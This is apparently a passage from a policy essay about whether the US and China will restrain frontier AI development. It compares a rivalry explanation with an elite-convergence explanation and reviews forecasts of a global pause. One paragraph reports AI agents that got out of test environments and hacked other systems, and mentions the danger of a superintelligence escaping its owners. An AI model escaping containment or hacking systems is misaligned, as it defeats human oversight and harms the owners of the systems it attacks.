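| Harm to the builder | Yes, if its owners lose control of it | Leaders may come to believe in this danger, or stop believing in it |

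Restraint probably depends most on a technology offering little advantage over rivals, and advanced AI clearly fails that condition. A country with far better AI than its rivals could expect advantages in cyberattacks, intelligence, weapons design and economic growth. Landmines offer far less, yet five countries withdrew from the treaty banning them when they felt threatened.

The most encouraging factor is that few states can develop frontier AI. An agreement between the United States and China could cover nearly all frontier development today, much as the early missile treaties needed only two parties. But as methods improve, new developers keep reaching what used to be the frontier. A pact that stopped the two countries at today's level would therefore have to include other countries within a few years, or restrict chip sales to them.

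How much the risk to the builder deters leaders depends heavily on what they believe. Soviet and American leaders could watch films of nuclear explosions and measure the fallout, but nobody has seen a superintelligence escape. Smaller accidents have begun to provide evidence. By October the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI about AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and on 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that only a crisis may make rapid progress towards global rules politically possible. The test ban came about in roughly that way, but an accident that one government blamed on another could just as easily speed up the race.

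### Which view has the better record so far?

The expectation that rivalry defeats restraint better explains what governments have refused to do. They have been willing to require reports, audits and tests, which barely delay a leading company, but not to limit what it builds. Nearly every offer to slow down has depended on China slowing down too. Rivalry also explains the chip controls and the enthusiasm for investment after DeepSeek's success.

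Convergence among elites explains the timing better than rivalry between states does. In 2023 governments with different interests began to worry about AI within months of each other, by early 2025 many were talking about growth instead, and by the autumn of 2026 the worry had returned. The balance of power did not shift back and forth that quickly. Hanson's claim that policy varies more over time than between countries fits Europe and America fairly well in these years. It fits China less well, because China regulated its public chatbots early and did not loosen those rules when the United States dropped Biden's.

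Neither view easily explains the sale of H200 chips to China, in which a government helped its main rival for money and perhaps influence. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models is also ambiguous. The government acted through export controls, so it may have been trying to keep a powerful tool away from foreigners, as a believer in rivalry would expect.

A temporary pause by one side would help test the two views. Suppose the United States paused training for six months, longer than a two-week delay but no longer than its lead. If China used the time to catch up, that would support the rivalry view. If Chinese companies and officials instead began to treat continued development as disreputable, as Chinese scientists did with gene-edited babies, that would support the convergence view. No government has tried this, and few people calling for a slowdown want their own country to try it.

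### Forecasts of an international slowdown

Most recent forecasts are given in words rather than numbers, and they cover different events. Amodei put the chance of China joining a global pause at "very low", though he thought it was worth trying. Shortly before the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers not to expect the two leaders to slow AI but not to rule it out. The summit produced a dialogue and an incident channel, so the advice not to expect a slowdown has held up so far. Kokotajlo and his interviewers discuss a deal with China as a decision for an American president in 2028 or 2029, which suggests that even Kokotajlo, who wants a deal, is planning for the next administration.

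More talks between the United States and China, and more shared language about risk, are very likely, since both governments have already agreed to them and they require few concessions. A verified agreement to stop training more capable models is unlikely in the next year or two, because it would need inspections that neither government has accepted and an American president who thinks the danger is real. It would be more likely after a serious accident, or if both governments came to fear losing control of their own systems more than they feared each other.

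Amodei considers a third outcome more realistic than a pause. Democracies would adopt security rules and export controls that also constrain China, while China would limit its own development because powerful AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. No treaty would be needed. The prediction relies on Chinese leaders having a selfish reason for caution, which is usually more reliable than a promise. But the same leaders might conclude that AI would strengthen their control. They already use it for censorship and surveillance, and a government that felt secure at home and was short of chips would have good reason to keep trying to catch up.
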